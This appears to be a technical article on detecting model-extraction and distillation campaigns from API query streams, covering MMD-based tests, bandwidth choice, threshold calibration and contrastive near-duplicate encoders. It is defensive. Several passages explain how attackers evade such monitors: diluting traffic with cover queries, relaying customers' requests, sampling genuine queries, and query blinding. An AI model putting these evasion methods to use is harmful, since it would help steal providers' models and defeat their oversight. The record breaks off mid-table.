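# Learned similarity and out-of-distribution detectors for model extraction queries

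## What a query-stream detector has to decide

Model extraction means training a substitute model on a target model's answers to chosen queries. The target usually sits behind an API, which lets clients send inputs and get outputs without seeing the model's parameters. Anyone with an account can store these inputs and outputs and use them as training data. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such attacks in terms of a target model, a substitute model, a set of queries and a query budget, which limits how many queries the attacker can send. The attacker does not need to recover the original parameters, because a copy that behaves similarly is enough to undercut a service that charges per query.

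*Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with images. The target, a classifier for CIFAR-10 (a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes), labelled 94.27 percent of the test images correctly. An attacker who knew the network's architecture but lacked its training data sent it photographs from another collection and trained a copy on the class probabilities it returned. The copy reached 87.11 percent accuracy. Two attacks that generated their own images produced copies with 91.12 and 89.01 percent accuracy, but used more queries. The second of these received only a single class label per image.

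Model extraction from language models is usually called distillation, which is a standard technique when developers apply it to their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three other laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of unauthorised distillation, collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic traced the earlier campaigns to particular laboratories largely through IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, none of which appears in a query's text.

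A query-stream detector works only from the queries. A neural network called the encoder turns each query into a vector, its embedding, so that distances between queries can be measured. The detector keeps a window of recent queries, either from one client (an account, or a group of accounts that the provider watches together) or from the whole service. It compares the window with a benign reference set, which represents normal use, and raises an alarm if the window looks out-of-distribution, meaning unlikely to have come from the same distribution as the reference set.

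### The queries an extractor sends

How hard the decision is depends mostly on where the attacker gets the queries. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) sorts the image attacks of its time into three kinds, which can be illustrated with one of its test cases, a classifier of German traffic signs. An attacker with no data can send synthetic noise, made of random pixel values, which resembles nothing a client would photograph. An attacker with a few real photographs of signs can send many slightly altered copies of each, often choosing the alterations to find where the target's answer changes from one class to another. An attacker without photographs of signs can also crawl the web for photographs of other things and have the target label them.

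Across three image tasks, Pal and colleagues found noise the easiest to reject, perturbed copies the next easiest, and natural images from another domain the hardest. The order makes sense because a perturbed copy looks normal on its own, but a stream of them contains many near-duplicates, which honest clients seldom send. A stream of web photographs lacks that pattern, so a detector can recognize it only by its subject matter. Noise is also a dated form of attack. The attacks that generated images against CIFAR-10 belong to a family that uses feedback to shape synthetic queries, for instance by looking for images on which the target model and the extracted copy disagree.

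Attack queries drawn from natural data close to the service's own task are even harder to detect. Mei and colleagues tested their detector on a CIFAR-10 model that received images from CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with a hundred classes, and then on a CIFAR-100 model that received CIFAR-10 images. For the CIFAR-10 model, a window of eight queries separated attack from benign traffic perfectly. For the CIFAR-100 model, they needed 256 queries, and a threshold that accepted 95 percent of benign traffic still let through 11 percent of the attack traffic.

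Text attackers start much closer to honest use. The extraction methods tested in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) draw on Wikipedia-like sentences, reading-comprehension prompts and medical questions, all of which a real client might send. A later benchmark, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), compared an attack that builds queries from templates and follow-up questions with one that takes prompts from a fixed pool of public chat logs and question sets. Two of the detectors recognised the template traffic, but the pool traffic stayed "largely indistinguishable" from benign use. In the benchmark's separate comparison of attacks, the copy trained on the pool traffic was slightly more accurate, averaging 61.1 percent against 59.1 for the copy trained on the template traffic.

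The limiting case is an attacker who sends other people's genuine queries. According to Anthropic's September account, Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, points out that such relayed requests may have the same distribution as ordinary traffic, in which case no monitor that sees only queries can tell them apart. Khilar is more hopeful about defending against attackers who disguise their own campaigns, because campaigns that evaded every detector in the experiments transferred at most 42 percent as much capability as a detectable one. In the benchmark, however, hiding did not reduce the capability transferred. A likely reason for the difference is that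 Khilar's student model lacked the skill in question, while the benchmark's attack comparison began from a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

### Why single queries do not settle it

Scoring each query on its own and blocking the unusual ones fails because honest clients send unusual queries and extractors send ordinary ones. In its February account, Anthropic paraphrases a typical distillation prompt, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with transparent reasoning. Nobody would block that prompt on its own, but it becomes recognisable as distillation when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

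Mei and colleagues set the threshold of a standard out-of-distribution score for single images so that 95 percent of benign queries passed. On the CIFAR-10 model, 35 percent of the attack images also passed. When the benign images came from a different source that shows the same kinds of object, the figure rose to 58 percent. Their own detector, which pools each account's recent queries, reduced these figures to zero with a window of eight queries and to about 1 percent with a window of sixteen. Each window in this test was wholly benign or wholly hostile, which makes detection easier. On text, Liu and colleagues tested two published single-query scorers on extraction queries and measured the AUROC, the probability, in percent, that a random attack query scores as more anomalous than a random benign one. The scorers got 49.5 and 70.1, where guessing gives 50.

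Accumulating scores over many queries makes a small difference between attack and benign queries easier to detect. If attack queries score a fifth of a standard deviation higher than benign ones on average, a single score is nearly useless, since an attack query outranks a benign one only about 56 percent of the time. But the average of n independent scores has a standard deviation smaller by a factor of √n, so over 400 queries the same shift amounts to four standard deviations of the average. Extraction needs many queries, so the defender has many scores to average.

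There are also practical reasons not to judge queries one at a time. Pal and colleagues note that an alarm for every odd query would overwhelm a provider's security team, and that an isolated outlier poses no extraction threat. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) models abuse of a hypothetical AI provider and calls a single transaction "almost information-free in isolation". Lee judges whole user sessions instead, because judging each query amounts to classifying noise and judging an account's entire history obscures when an attack begins.

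Someone still has to decide whose queries go into the window. Watching each account separately works against an attacker with one account. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account average out at fewer than 700 per fraudulent account, though, and the detector of Liu and colleagues uses windows of 1,500 queries by default. Many of those accounts might never have filled one. The alternative is to pool the traffic of many accounts, at the price of dilution. If $P_b$ is the distribution of benign queries, $P_a$ that of attack queries and $\rho$ the attacker fraction (the share of the window's queries that serve extraction), then the window is a sample from

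$$(1-\rho)P_b + \rho P_a.$$

Under this mixture, the average embedding is only $\rho$ times as far from the benign average as it would be under a pure attack. At an attacker fraction of 5 percent, the shift is a twentieth as large, and the detector can compensate only by using a larger sample.

### The assumption behind all of these detectors

Mei and colleagues explicitly state a "fundamental assumption" that other designs leave implicit. They assume that benign queries are, overall, semantically more similar to the defender's training data than malicious queries are, and that the encoder can capture the difference. They regard this assumption as necessary, since without it the detection problem has no solution. Because the assumption applies only overall, individual honest queries can be far from the training data and individual attack queries can be close to it, provided the collections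 differ.

Pal and colleagues rely on the same idea, expecting honest users' queries to resemble the confidential training set more closely than an attacker's do. Liu and colleagues use logged benign traffic instead of the training set, which suits a language model better because its training text and its users' prompts are different kinds of writing. Both methods use the defender's data to define normal queries.

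The usual argument for the first half, made by Mei and colleagues, is that an attacker who already had plenty of data like the training set would have no need to steal the model. This is persuasive for a traffic-sign classifier, where labelled photographs are scarce. It is much weaker for a chat model, where realistic questions are easy to get and the attacker lacks the answers. A laboratory with its own customers, for example, has a ready supply of such questions.

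Suppose that in a share $\pi$ of weeks, some honest group's queries follow the same distribution as the campaign's. Khilar shows that no test with a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ can then catch the campaign with probability above $\alpha/\pi$. If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the provider tolerates a 1 percent false alarm rate, even the best possible detector catches the campaign at most one time in ten. An honest customer who benchmarks a model from several accounts is one such group, because their queries look just like a distiller's.

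The encoder can also fail on its own. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign added to each request a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning, and much of the underlying work was software engineering. An encoder that mainly captures topic might well place those requests among ordinary coding traffic.

### Building a detector, step by step

Whatever the encoder, the builder faces the same choices in roughly the same order.

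1. Collect a benign reference set. It can be the target's training data or a log of past traffic. Some of it should stay out of the calibration: Liu and colleagues hold back 20 percent of their benign queries and measure false alarms only on those.
2. Choose an encoder. The candidates are the protected model's own internal layers, a network trained for the purpose, or a general text encoder taken off the shelf.
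3. Choose a statistic that reduces the comparison of window and reference to one number, and a window size to go with it. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel-based distance between two distributions that needs only a sample of each.
4. Set the threshold above which the number triggers an alarm. Defenders rarely have examples of the attack to come, so they calibrate on benign data. Liu and colleagues compare benign batches with one another many times and take the 95th percentile of the results. Mei and colleagues instead fix how much accuracy the protected model may lose on its own test set, one ten-thousandth in their experiments, and derive the threshold from that.
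5. Maintain the detector. Benign queries change over time (drift), and attack queries can slip into the reference set (contamination). Pal and colleagues suggest adding a client's queries to the training data after the security team has dismissed an alarm as false, which keeps the detector current but also admits an attacker whom the team has cleared by mistake.

The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. Pal and colleagues send alarms to people, who inspect the account. Mei and colleagues' system answers flagged queries with a random label, which ruins the attacker's training data but also gives wrong answers to honest clients who trigger the alarm.

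### False alarms, detections and rare attackers

Two rates measure a detector's performance. The false alarm rate is the share of benign windows or clients that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of attack windows or clients that it flags. Liu and colleagues frame the task as maximising the detection rate while keeping the false alarm rate below a chosen level $\alpha$. Papers differ on which class counts as "positive". Mei and colleagues call benign queries positive, so their "false positive rate" is the share of attack traffic that gets through, the reverse of what most readers will expect.

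A detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent sound respectable. Whether they are depends on how many clients are attackers. Take a service with 100,000 clients, of whom 50 belong to an extraction campaign, the proportion that Khilar uses to illustrate production scale. The detector flags 45 of the 50. What else it flags depends on the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | Honest clients flagged | Attackers flagged | Share of flagged clients who are attackers |
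|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 5,000 | 45 | 0.9% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 45 | 4% |
| 0.3% | about 300 | 45 | 13% |
| 0.05% | about 50 | 45 | 47% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 45 | 82% |

The last column is the detector's precision. With detection rate $d$, false alarm rate $f$ and a share $q$ of clients who are attackers, it equals

$$\frac{dq}{dq + f(1-q)},$$

so an alarm is more likely right than wrong only if $f$ is below roughly $dq$, here 0.045 percent. Catching all 50 attackers instead of 45 would barely change the table. Lee assumes a less extreme setting, with attackers making up at most a few percent of accounts on a platform that checks payment and identity. If 2 percent of clients were attackers, a 1 percent false alarm rate would already make about two alarms in three correct.

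It also matters whether a false-positive rate is per window or per client. At 0.3 percent per window, about 26 percent of honest clients who fill 100 windows would be flagged at least once if the windows were independent.

Rates this low are hard to verify. Khilar ran one detector on 960 benign windows without a false alarm, but the windows came from only 24 weeks of traffic, and windows from the same week share that week's topics and habits. Khilar therefore treats each week as the independent unit and concludes that the data show only that the false alarm rate is below about 12 percent. Treating every window as independent would have given a bound of about 0.3 percent.

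## Measuring the gap between a client's queries and benign ones

Once the encoder has turned queries into vectors, the simplest way to compare a window of queries with the benign reference set is to average each set's vectors and measure the distance between the two averages. If a client asks only medical questions, the window's average moves towards the medical part of the space, and the distance grows.

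However, two sets of queries can differ even when their average embeddings match. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, with half of all benign queries at 0 and half at 2, and all of an attacker's queries at 1. Both averages would be 1, although no attack query would coincide with a benign one. A detector that also averaged the squares would find a difference, since the benign squares average 2 and the attacker's average 1. Averaging cubes and higher powers would reveal further differences.

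The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes this idea as far as it will go. It maps each embedding $x$ to a long list of features $\phi(x)$, averages the lists on each side, and measures the distance between the averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\phi(x)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\,\phi(y)\,\big\|.$$

In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012), the standard reference for the method, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues start from a different definition and prove that the two are equivalent. They search a family of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between $P$ and $Q$. The statistic is called the maximum mean discrepancy because it is this largest difference in means.

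### The kernel form and its estimator

Nobody has to write the features out. Squaring the distance leaves only inner products of feature lists, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ is a function that returns such an inner product directly from the two embeddings. With $x,x'$ drawn independently from $P$ and $y,y'$ from $Q$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

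The kernel measures similarity, so the formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If both groups have the same distribution, pairs across the groups are on average as similar as pairs within a group, and the terms cancel.

The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

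which equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets. With $\sigma=1$, the squared MMD between the benign queries at 0 and 2 and the attacker's at 1 is 0.35. Gretton and colleagues show that with a Gaussian kernel MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Some kernels lack this property: a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot separate distributions that share a mean and a variance. The guarantee covers embeddings only, and if the encoder maps an extraction prompt and an honest one to the same point, no kernel can pull them apart.

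A detector has only samples, $x_1,\dots,x_m$ from the reference set and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from the window. Gretton and colleagues' unbiased estimator replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of different queries:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_u=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'}k(x_i,x_{i'})+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j\neq j'}k(y_j,y_{j'})-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

Take a reference set with two queries, at 0 and 1, a window with two queries, at 2 and 3, and $\sigma=1$. Points at distance 1 have similarity 0.607, at distance 2 they have 0.135, and at distance 3 they have 0.011. The single pair within each group is at distance 1, which contributes 0.607 twice. The four mixed pairs have similarities 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, with an average of 0.222. The estimate is therefore

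$$0.607+0.607-2\times 0.222=0.77.$$

If the window instead holds queries at 0 and 1, exactly like the reference set, the mixed pairs average 0.803 because two of them pair identical points. The estimate is then $0.607+0.607-2\times0.803=-0.39$. An unbiased estimate of a squared distance can be negative even though the squared distance itself cannot. When both samples come from the same distribution, negative estimates offset positive ones, so the average is zero.

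### Why a plain estimate never settles at zero

An alternative is to compute the distance between the two sample averages directly. This estimator also counts each query's similarity to itself, and it can never be negative. In the example, it gives 1.16 for the first window and exactly 0 for the second.

The cost is an upward bias. A sample of $m$ queries has $m^2$ ordered pairs, and $m$ of them pair a query with itself and have similarity 1. If two different benign queries have average similarity $\kappa$, the average within the sample is therefore not $\kappa$ but $\kappa+(1-\kappa)/m$. The mixed pairs get no such boost. For two benign samples, the plain squared estimate then has the expected value

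$$(1-\kappa)\left(\frac1m+\frac1n\right),$$

although the true value is zero. With $\kappa=0.5$ and 20 queries on each side this is 0.05, or 0.22 after taking the square root. With 1,500 on each side it is 0.0007, or 0.026. As Schrab (2025) shows in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*, the plain estimate tends to $1/m+1/n$ when the bandwidth shrinks to zero, whatever the two distributions are.

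The floor depends on the sample sizes and on $\kappa$, which in turn depends on the encoder and the bandwidth, so a threshold chosen for one system can't be reused in another. For example, the image detector of Pal and colleagues repeatedly draws 20 queries from a client's window and 20 from the training data, computes the plain unsquared MMD, and averages 100 such results. Averaging reduces the variance of the result but does not lower the floor, because every draw contains it. They found that a threshold of 0.25 admitted honest clients who sent images of the classes in the training data, and that 0.5 also admitted those who sent similar images from unseen classes.

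Those figures apply only to that encoder. Suppose another encoder spread benign images over its 32 output dimensions like a standard normal distribution. With the five Gaussian kernels that Pal and colleagues add together, two benign samples of 20 would lie about 0.47 apart, and a threshold of 0.25 would flag nearly every honest client. Raising the sample size from 20 queries to 80 would halve the distance between benign samples, so a threshold set for 20 would be looser than necessary.

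The unbiased estimator has no such floor, because its average on benign queries is zero for every encoder and sample size. Its spread around zero still depends on both, so it also needs a separate threshold for each system.

### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines which distances count as close. If $\sigma$ is far smaller than the distances between queries, each query is similar only to itself, so every similarity in the unbiased estimate goes to zero. If $\sigma$ is far larger, all pairs are about equally similar and the terms cancel. Either way, the estimate approaches zero however different the two distributions are, which is why Schrab stresses the choice of bandwidth.

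The most common way to set $\sigma$ is the median rule, which uses the median distance between pairs of points. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017) note in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* that the rule has two versions. One sets $\sigma^2$ to half the median squared distance, and the other sets it to the full median squared distance. A typical pair has a similarity of 0.37 under the first and 0.61 under the second, so two programs that both use the median rule can return different scores for the same window.

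The median rule works well as a default. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) compared it with fixed bandwidths from 0.1 to 10 in a related family of tests. The median rule detected differences about as often as the best fixed value, while 0.1 and 10 detected noticeably fewer. The false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5 percent for all six settings. For high-dimensional data, *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) calculates that the rule sets $\sigma^2$ to roughly twice the total variance of the points. That value is at the edge of the range the paper's theory covers, but the paper calls it a reasonable default.

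The median rule does worse when the difference between distributions is subtle. Garreau and colleagues compared its bandwidth with the one that maximises a test's power, using pairs of one-dimensional normal distributions. The two bandwidths were nearly equal when the distributions' means were far apart, but the median rule gave too wide a kernel when the distributions differed in spread. Garreau and colleagues suspect the same happens in many tasks where the distributions are not well separated. A window with only a little attack traffic is not well separated from benign traffic.

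Extraction traffic can also differ from honest traffic mainly in how many queries lie very close together. Suppose unrelated honest queries are typically at distance 1 from each other, and an attacker's rephrasings of one template are at distance 0.1. A Gaussian kernel with $\sigma=1$ gives these pairs similarities of 0.61 and 0.995, a small contrast. With $\sigma=0.25$ the similarities are 0.0003 and 0.92, so the rephrasings become almost the only similar pairs in the window.

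Most designs combine several bandwidths because a defender cannot know the scale at which the next attack's queries will differ from benign ones. An average of kernels is itself a kernel, and its squared MMD is the average of the separate squared MMDs. If only one of four bandwidths shows a gap, the combined score is therefore a quarter of that bandwidth's squared MMD. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) reports that combining kernels can improve power significantly, though it weights them by their joint variability instead of averaging them. Liu and colleagues average four Gaussian kernels, at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the median bandwidth. Only one of these is below the median, but Garreau and colleagues' results suggest that subtle differences call for narrower kernels, so a quarter or an eighth of the median might be worth adding. The defender could instead tune the bandwidth for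 maximum power, but that requires examples of the attack.

Whatever rule sets the kernel bandwidth, it should run once, on benign data. Gretton and colleagues compute the median distance over both samples together and warn that choosing a kernel from the sample under test can change the distribution of the statistic, although they saw little effect in practice. A monitor has a further reason to fix the bandwidth in advance. If the bandwidth were recomputed for each window, a window full of distant queries would widen the kernel and lower that window's score.

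### How dilution weakens the signal

Dilution shifts the average feature list just as it shifts the average embedding: at an attacker fraction of $\rho$, the window's average lies only $\rho$ times as far from the benign one as under a pure attack. Squaring the distance gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{window},P_b)=\rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_a,P_b).$$

At an attacker fraction of 10 percent, one hundredth of the pure-attack value remains. At 5 percent, one four-hundredth remains.

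The detector has to distinguish this remaining difference from the random variation among benign windows. Averages over $n$ queries fluctuate in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so squared distances between them fluctuate in proportion to $1/n$. Gretton and colleagues prove the precise version for the unbiased estimator. An attack becomes detectable once $\rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_a,P_b)$ exceeds some constant times $1/n$, so the window must grow in proportion to $1/\rho^2$.

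Suppose pure attack traffic has a squared MMD of 0.2 and 95 percent of benign windows score below $0.5/n$. Both numbers are invented, but the ratios between the rows below do not depend on them.

| Attacker fraction | Squared MMD | Window size at which it reaches the threshold | Attack queries in that window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.002 | 250 | 25 |
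| 5% | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 1% | 0.00002 | 25,000 | 250 |

At these sizes the detector would catch roughly half of the attack windows, and reliable detection needs somewhat larger ones. Liu and colleagues' measurements on text are consistent with this, since they show almost no detection in windows of 100 queries when 5 percent are attack queries. The last column shows what the attacker gains. Halving the attack fraction quadruples the window the defender needs but only doubles the number of attack queries that fit into it. An attacker who mixes in cover queries has to pay for 19 of them per useful query at a 5 percent fraction. In a window that pools many accounts, other customers' queries provide the cover at no charge to the attacker.

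In Gretton and colleagues' formula, the benign fluctuations are proportional to $1/m+1/n$, so enlarging the reference set from the size of the window to an unlimited size only halves them, though this takes the defender only some computation. Existing methods for choosing a kernel often assume samples of equal size, which can force a user to throw data away. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) extends the theory to samples of unequal size.

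The full estimator compares all pairs, so its computation grows quadratically, but a window of 1,500 queries and an equal reference batch need only about 4.5 million kernel evaluations, which is little work for a modern processor. Gretton and colleagues offer a streaming version that uses each query in only a few comparisons and needs almost no memory. Its fluctuations on benign traffic shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$, however, so the required window grows as $1/\rho^4$. Going from a 10 percent fraction to 5 percent then takes sixteen times the traffic, compared with four times for the full estimator.

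### Setting the threshold from benign traffic

Theory supplies thresholds that are valid for every distribution. For a kernel that never exceeds 1 and samples of equal size $n$, Gretton and colleagues prove that the plain, unsquared MMD of two samples from one distribution stays below

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\left(1+\sqrt{2\ln\frac1\alpha}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For 1,500 queries and a false alarm rate of 5 percent this comes to 0.126, or 0.016 when squared. In the example above, a window with a 10 percent attacker fraction has a squared MMD of 0.002, far too little to raise an alarm. Gretton and colleagues themselves call these bounds conservative.

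Detectors therefore measure how much benign batches differ from one another:

1. Split the benign log into a reference pool and a held-out part.
2. Fix the encoder, the kernel, the bandwidths, the window size and the way in which a score is computed.
3. Draw a batch of window size from the reference pool and score it against other benign queries, exactly as if it were a live window. Repeat this many times (Liu and colleagues do it 1,000 times).
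4. Take a high percentile of these scores as the threshold. The 95th aims at a false alarm rate of 5 percent.
5. Score windows from the held-out part and count how many exceed the threshold. If the share is far from the target, something in the earlier steps is wrong.

The operator can also use the stored scores to grade alarms. The share of benign scores that exceed a live window's score is an empirical p-value, so an analyst can start with the most extreme windows. However, a very strict threshold needs many more scores. With 1,000 scores, a false alarm rate of 0.05 percent would leave half a score above the threshold, so the operator couldn't read that percentile from the data.

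The third step is easy to get wrong because the threshold must come from scores computed the same way as the live scores. Liu and colleagues set their threshold from scores that compare one benign batch with one other, but score each live window as an average over 20 reference batches. Part of the variation in a single comparison comes from the window and part from the reference batch, and averaging removes most of the second part. If the batches are independent, the spread of the averaged score is little more than half that of a single comparison. The 95th percentile of single comparisons is then much too high a threshold for averaged scores, which explains why their measured false alarm rate was 5.3 percent with one reference batch and 0.3 percent with 20. This mistake reduced false alarms, and a provider may well want a rate of 0.3 percent, but it should set that rate deliberately by choosing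 a higher percentile of averaged scores. The opposite mismatch, a threshold from averaged scores applied to single comparisons, would flag many more honest clients than planned.

Other mismatches cause similar errors. A threshold set on windows of 1,500 queries is too low for an account that has sent only 500, because benign scores vary more in small windows. If the two batches in a calibration pair can contain the same queries, they look more alike than two fresh samples would. For batches drawn independently from a pool of $N$ queries, this overlap lowers the average score by $2(1-\kappa)/N$. With a pool of 3,000 and $\kappa=0.5$, the reduction is 0.0003, as large as the whole threshold in the example above at a window of 1,500. Drawing batches that share no queries avoids this. Even with a flawless calibration, random batches mix queries from all clients, so they vary less than the queries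 of real clients, who each have their own habits.

### Averaging scores query by query

A design that takes less computation gives each query its own anomaly score and averages the scores over the window. One such score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the benign average, scaled by the benign spread in each direction. Liu and colleagues test an energy score based on a query's distances to the centres of clusters of benign embeddings.

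Averaging per-query scores compares the window with the reference set using one function, fixed in advance. MMD, as Gretton and colleagues define it, uses the function from a given family whose average differs most between the two, so the function depends on the attack.

In the example with benign queries at 0 and 2, the benign mean and variance are both 1. An attacker's queries at 1 have a Mahalanobis distance of zero, so they score as more normal than any benign query, and an alarm triggered only by high scores never goes off. If the attacker sends every query at 2 instead, the average score equals the benign average, so no threshold on the average can separate the attacker from benign clients. The squared MMD is 0.43, because the window contains only one of the two benign query values. An honest client who asks about only one topic would produce the same squared MMD.

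This blind spot appeared in three of the fourteen pairings of an attack with a source of honest queries that Liu and colleagues tested, where the energy score flagged none of the windows that consisted entirely of attack queries. In one of these pairings, the attack queries were Wikipedia text and the honest ones were reading-comprehension questions. The detection rate fell from 20 percent to zero as the attacker fraction rose from 5 to 50 percent, and 26 percent of benign windows raised false alarms. Adding attack queries made a window look more normal, presumably because the Wikipedia sentences lay closer to the cluster centres than the honest questions did. MMD flagged all of the pure attack windows in the three pairings.

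A well-chosen fixed function can beat a search over functions, as in MMD. Its signal is proportional to $\rho$ and its noise to $1/\sqrt n$, so the required window size still grows as $1/\rho^2$, but none of the noise comes from irrelevant directions. Liu and colleagues tested queries built from Wikipedia text against social-media posts from a hate-speech collection. At a 5 percent attacker fraction, the averaged Mahalanobis distance caught 99 percent of windows with no false alarms, while MMD caught 54 percent. When they tested Wikipedia-based queries against sentence pairs from a test of logical inference, at a 10 percent attacker fraction, MMD caught every window and the Mahalanobis distance caught 21 percent. MMD's overly strict threshold may explain part of its lower detection rate in the first comparison. Distances that use only the mean and covariance of each collection, such as the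 Fréchet distance, fall between the fixed-function and search designs.

Averaged scores are also fragile, which the overall false alarm rate hides. Across the fourteen pairings, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 14.2 percent of benign windows, against 0.3 percent for MMD. For the medical queries, its false alarm rate over three random splits of the data had a mean of 33.3 percent and a standard deviation of 47.1, which is only possible if it flagged every benign window in one split and none in the other two. The average of 1,500 scores varies very little, so the threshold sits very close to the benign level, and a small constant offset between the calibration data and the held-out data pushes every window over it. Such an offset could come from fitting the covariance to the same queries that set the threshold, since new queries then look slightly farther away than the fitted ones.

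Per-query scores do tell an analyst which queries caused an alarm. MMD can supply this too. For any query $t$, the difference

$$\frac1n\sum_{j}k(y_j,t)-\frac1m\sum_{i}k(x_i,t)$$

estimates, up to scale, the function on which window and reference set differ most. Queries with the highest values are common in the window and rare in benign traffic, so they are the ones to read first.

Both designs ignore the order and timing of the queries. An attacker with no customer requests to relay can still approximate honest traffic. In a method described by Gretton and colleagues, the attacker collects as many genuine queries as the square of the window size, or 2.25 million for a window of 1,500, and sends random draws from that collection. About 60 percent of such windows contain no repeated query, and those are distributed exactly like honest traffic.

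## Training an encoder to spot near-duplicate queries

A provider can sometimes recognise an attack from one client's queries alone, because they are too similar to one another. The first detectors built around a purpose-trained encoder, published between 2019 and 2021, relied on this similarity. They protected image classifiers, and their results apply to the attacks of those years.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the method to detect searches for adversarial examples rather than model extraction. Adversarial examples are images altered so slightly that a person sees no change, but the classifier now gets them wrong. An attacker who sees only the predicted class has to find them by trial and error. Among the attacks tested, NES sends many noisy copies of an image to estimate how small changes affect the answer, while the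 boundary attack moves in small steps along the border between two classes. Both attacks send the target thousands of variations on one image.

### Comparing each query with the account's earlier ones

The detector embeds every query and stores the embedding in a separate history for each account. It measures the average distance from each new query to its 50 nearest neighbours in that history. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector flags the account and clears its history. The provider can then ban the account immediately or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for the attacker to work out which query triggered the flag.

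Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 percent of CIFAR-10's training images if a client sent the whole set in random order. An honest query rarely has many close neighbours, so requiring more neighbours allows a looser threshold at the same false alarm rate. But the detector cannot react until the history holds that many queries. In their data, the gain from adding neighbours levelled off at around 50.

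An earlier detector, *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), measured the pixel distances between a client's images and raised an alarm if they did not follow a normal distribution. Chen and colleagues object that a small shift or rotation greatly changes the pixel distance although the picture is the same, and that an attacker can add dummy queries until the distances look normal again. Pixel distances also require the provider to store every customer's images. An embedding of 256 numbers takes far less space. At Google's rate limit at the time, 1,800 queries a minute, the embeddings of a client's last 100 hours of queries would fit into 5.5 gigabytes, which cost about 14 cents a month to store.

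### Teaching the encoder what counts as the same picture

The encoder has to place altered versions of one picture close together and different pictures far apart. Chen and colleagues first trained a small network to classify CIFAR-10 images, which it did with 76 percent accuracy. They then replaced its last layer with a new one that outputs the 256 numbers, and continued training on pairs of images with a contrastive loss:

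$$L=\|e_i-e_p\|^2+\max\!\big(0,\;m^2-\|e_j-e_n\|^2\big).$$

$e_i$ and $e_p$ are the embeddings of a positive pair, an image and an altered copy of it, while $e_j$ and $e_n$ are the embeddings of a negative pair, two different training images. The first term grows with the distance between the image and its copy. The second penalises different images only if they are closer than the margin $m$, so training doesn't push distant images further apart. With the chosen margin, $m=\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$, two different images at distance 2 add a penalty of 6, and two at distance 4 add none.

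The positive pairs come from eight random alterations: two kinds of noise, shifting, rotating, cropping and resizing, and changes to brightness, contrast and pixel scale. A negative pair can be images of two different dogs, so the loss pushes apart images of the same class, which the network had learned to group together as a classifier. Training the encoder requires a collection of images but no examples of attacks, and here the defender used the protected model's own training data.

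### How well it resisted disguised queries

In their ordinary form, the NES attack needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms, and the boundary attack needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. In both cases the detector raised an alarm about every 51 queries, which is as often as it can, because it needs 50 neighbours and clears its history after each alarm. If the attacker loses an account with every alarm, the boundary attack takes 288 accounts to produce one adversarial image.

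An attacker who knows about the detector can disguise the queries by altering each image enough that it no longer resembles the previous one, but not enough to change the target's answer. Chen and colleagues call this query blinding. They tried the alterations used to train the encoder. They also trained an auto-encoder, a network that reconstructs its input, to change an image's pixels as much as possible while still getting the same label. The table gives the results for NES with strong alterations, and its last two columns show the number of queries per alarm.

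| Disguise | Alarms, trained encoder | Alarms, pixel distance | Queries per alarm, trained encoder | Queries per alarm, pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 481 | 60 | 51 | 408 |
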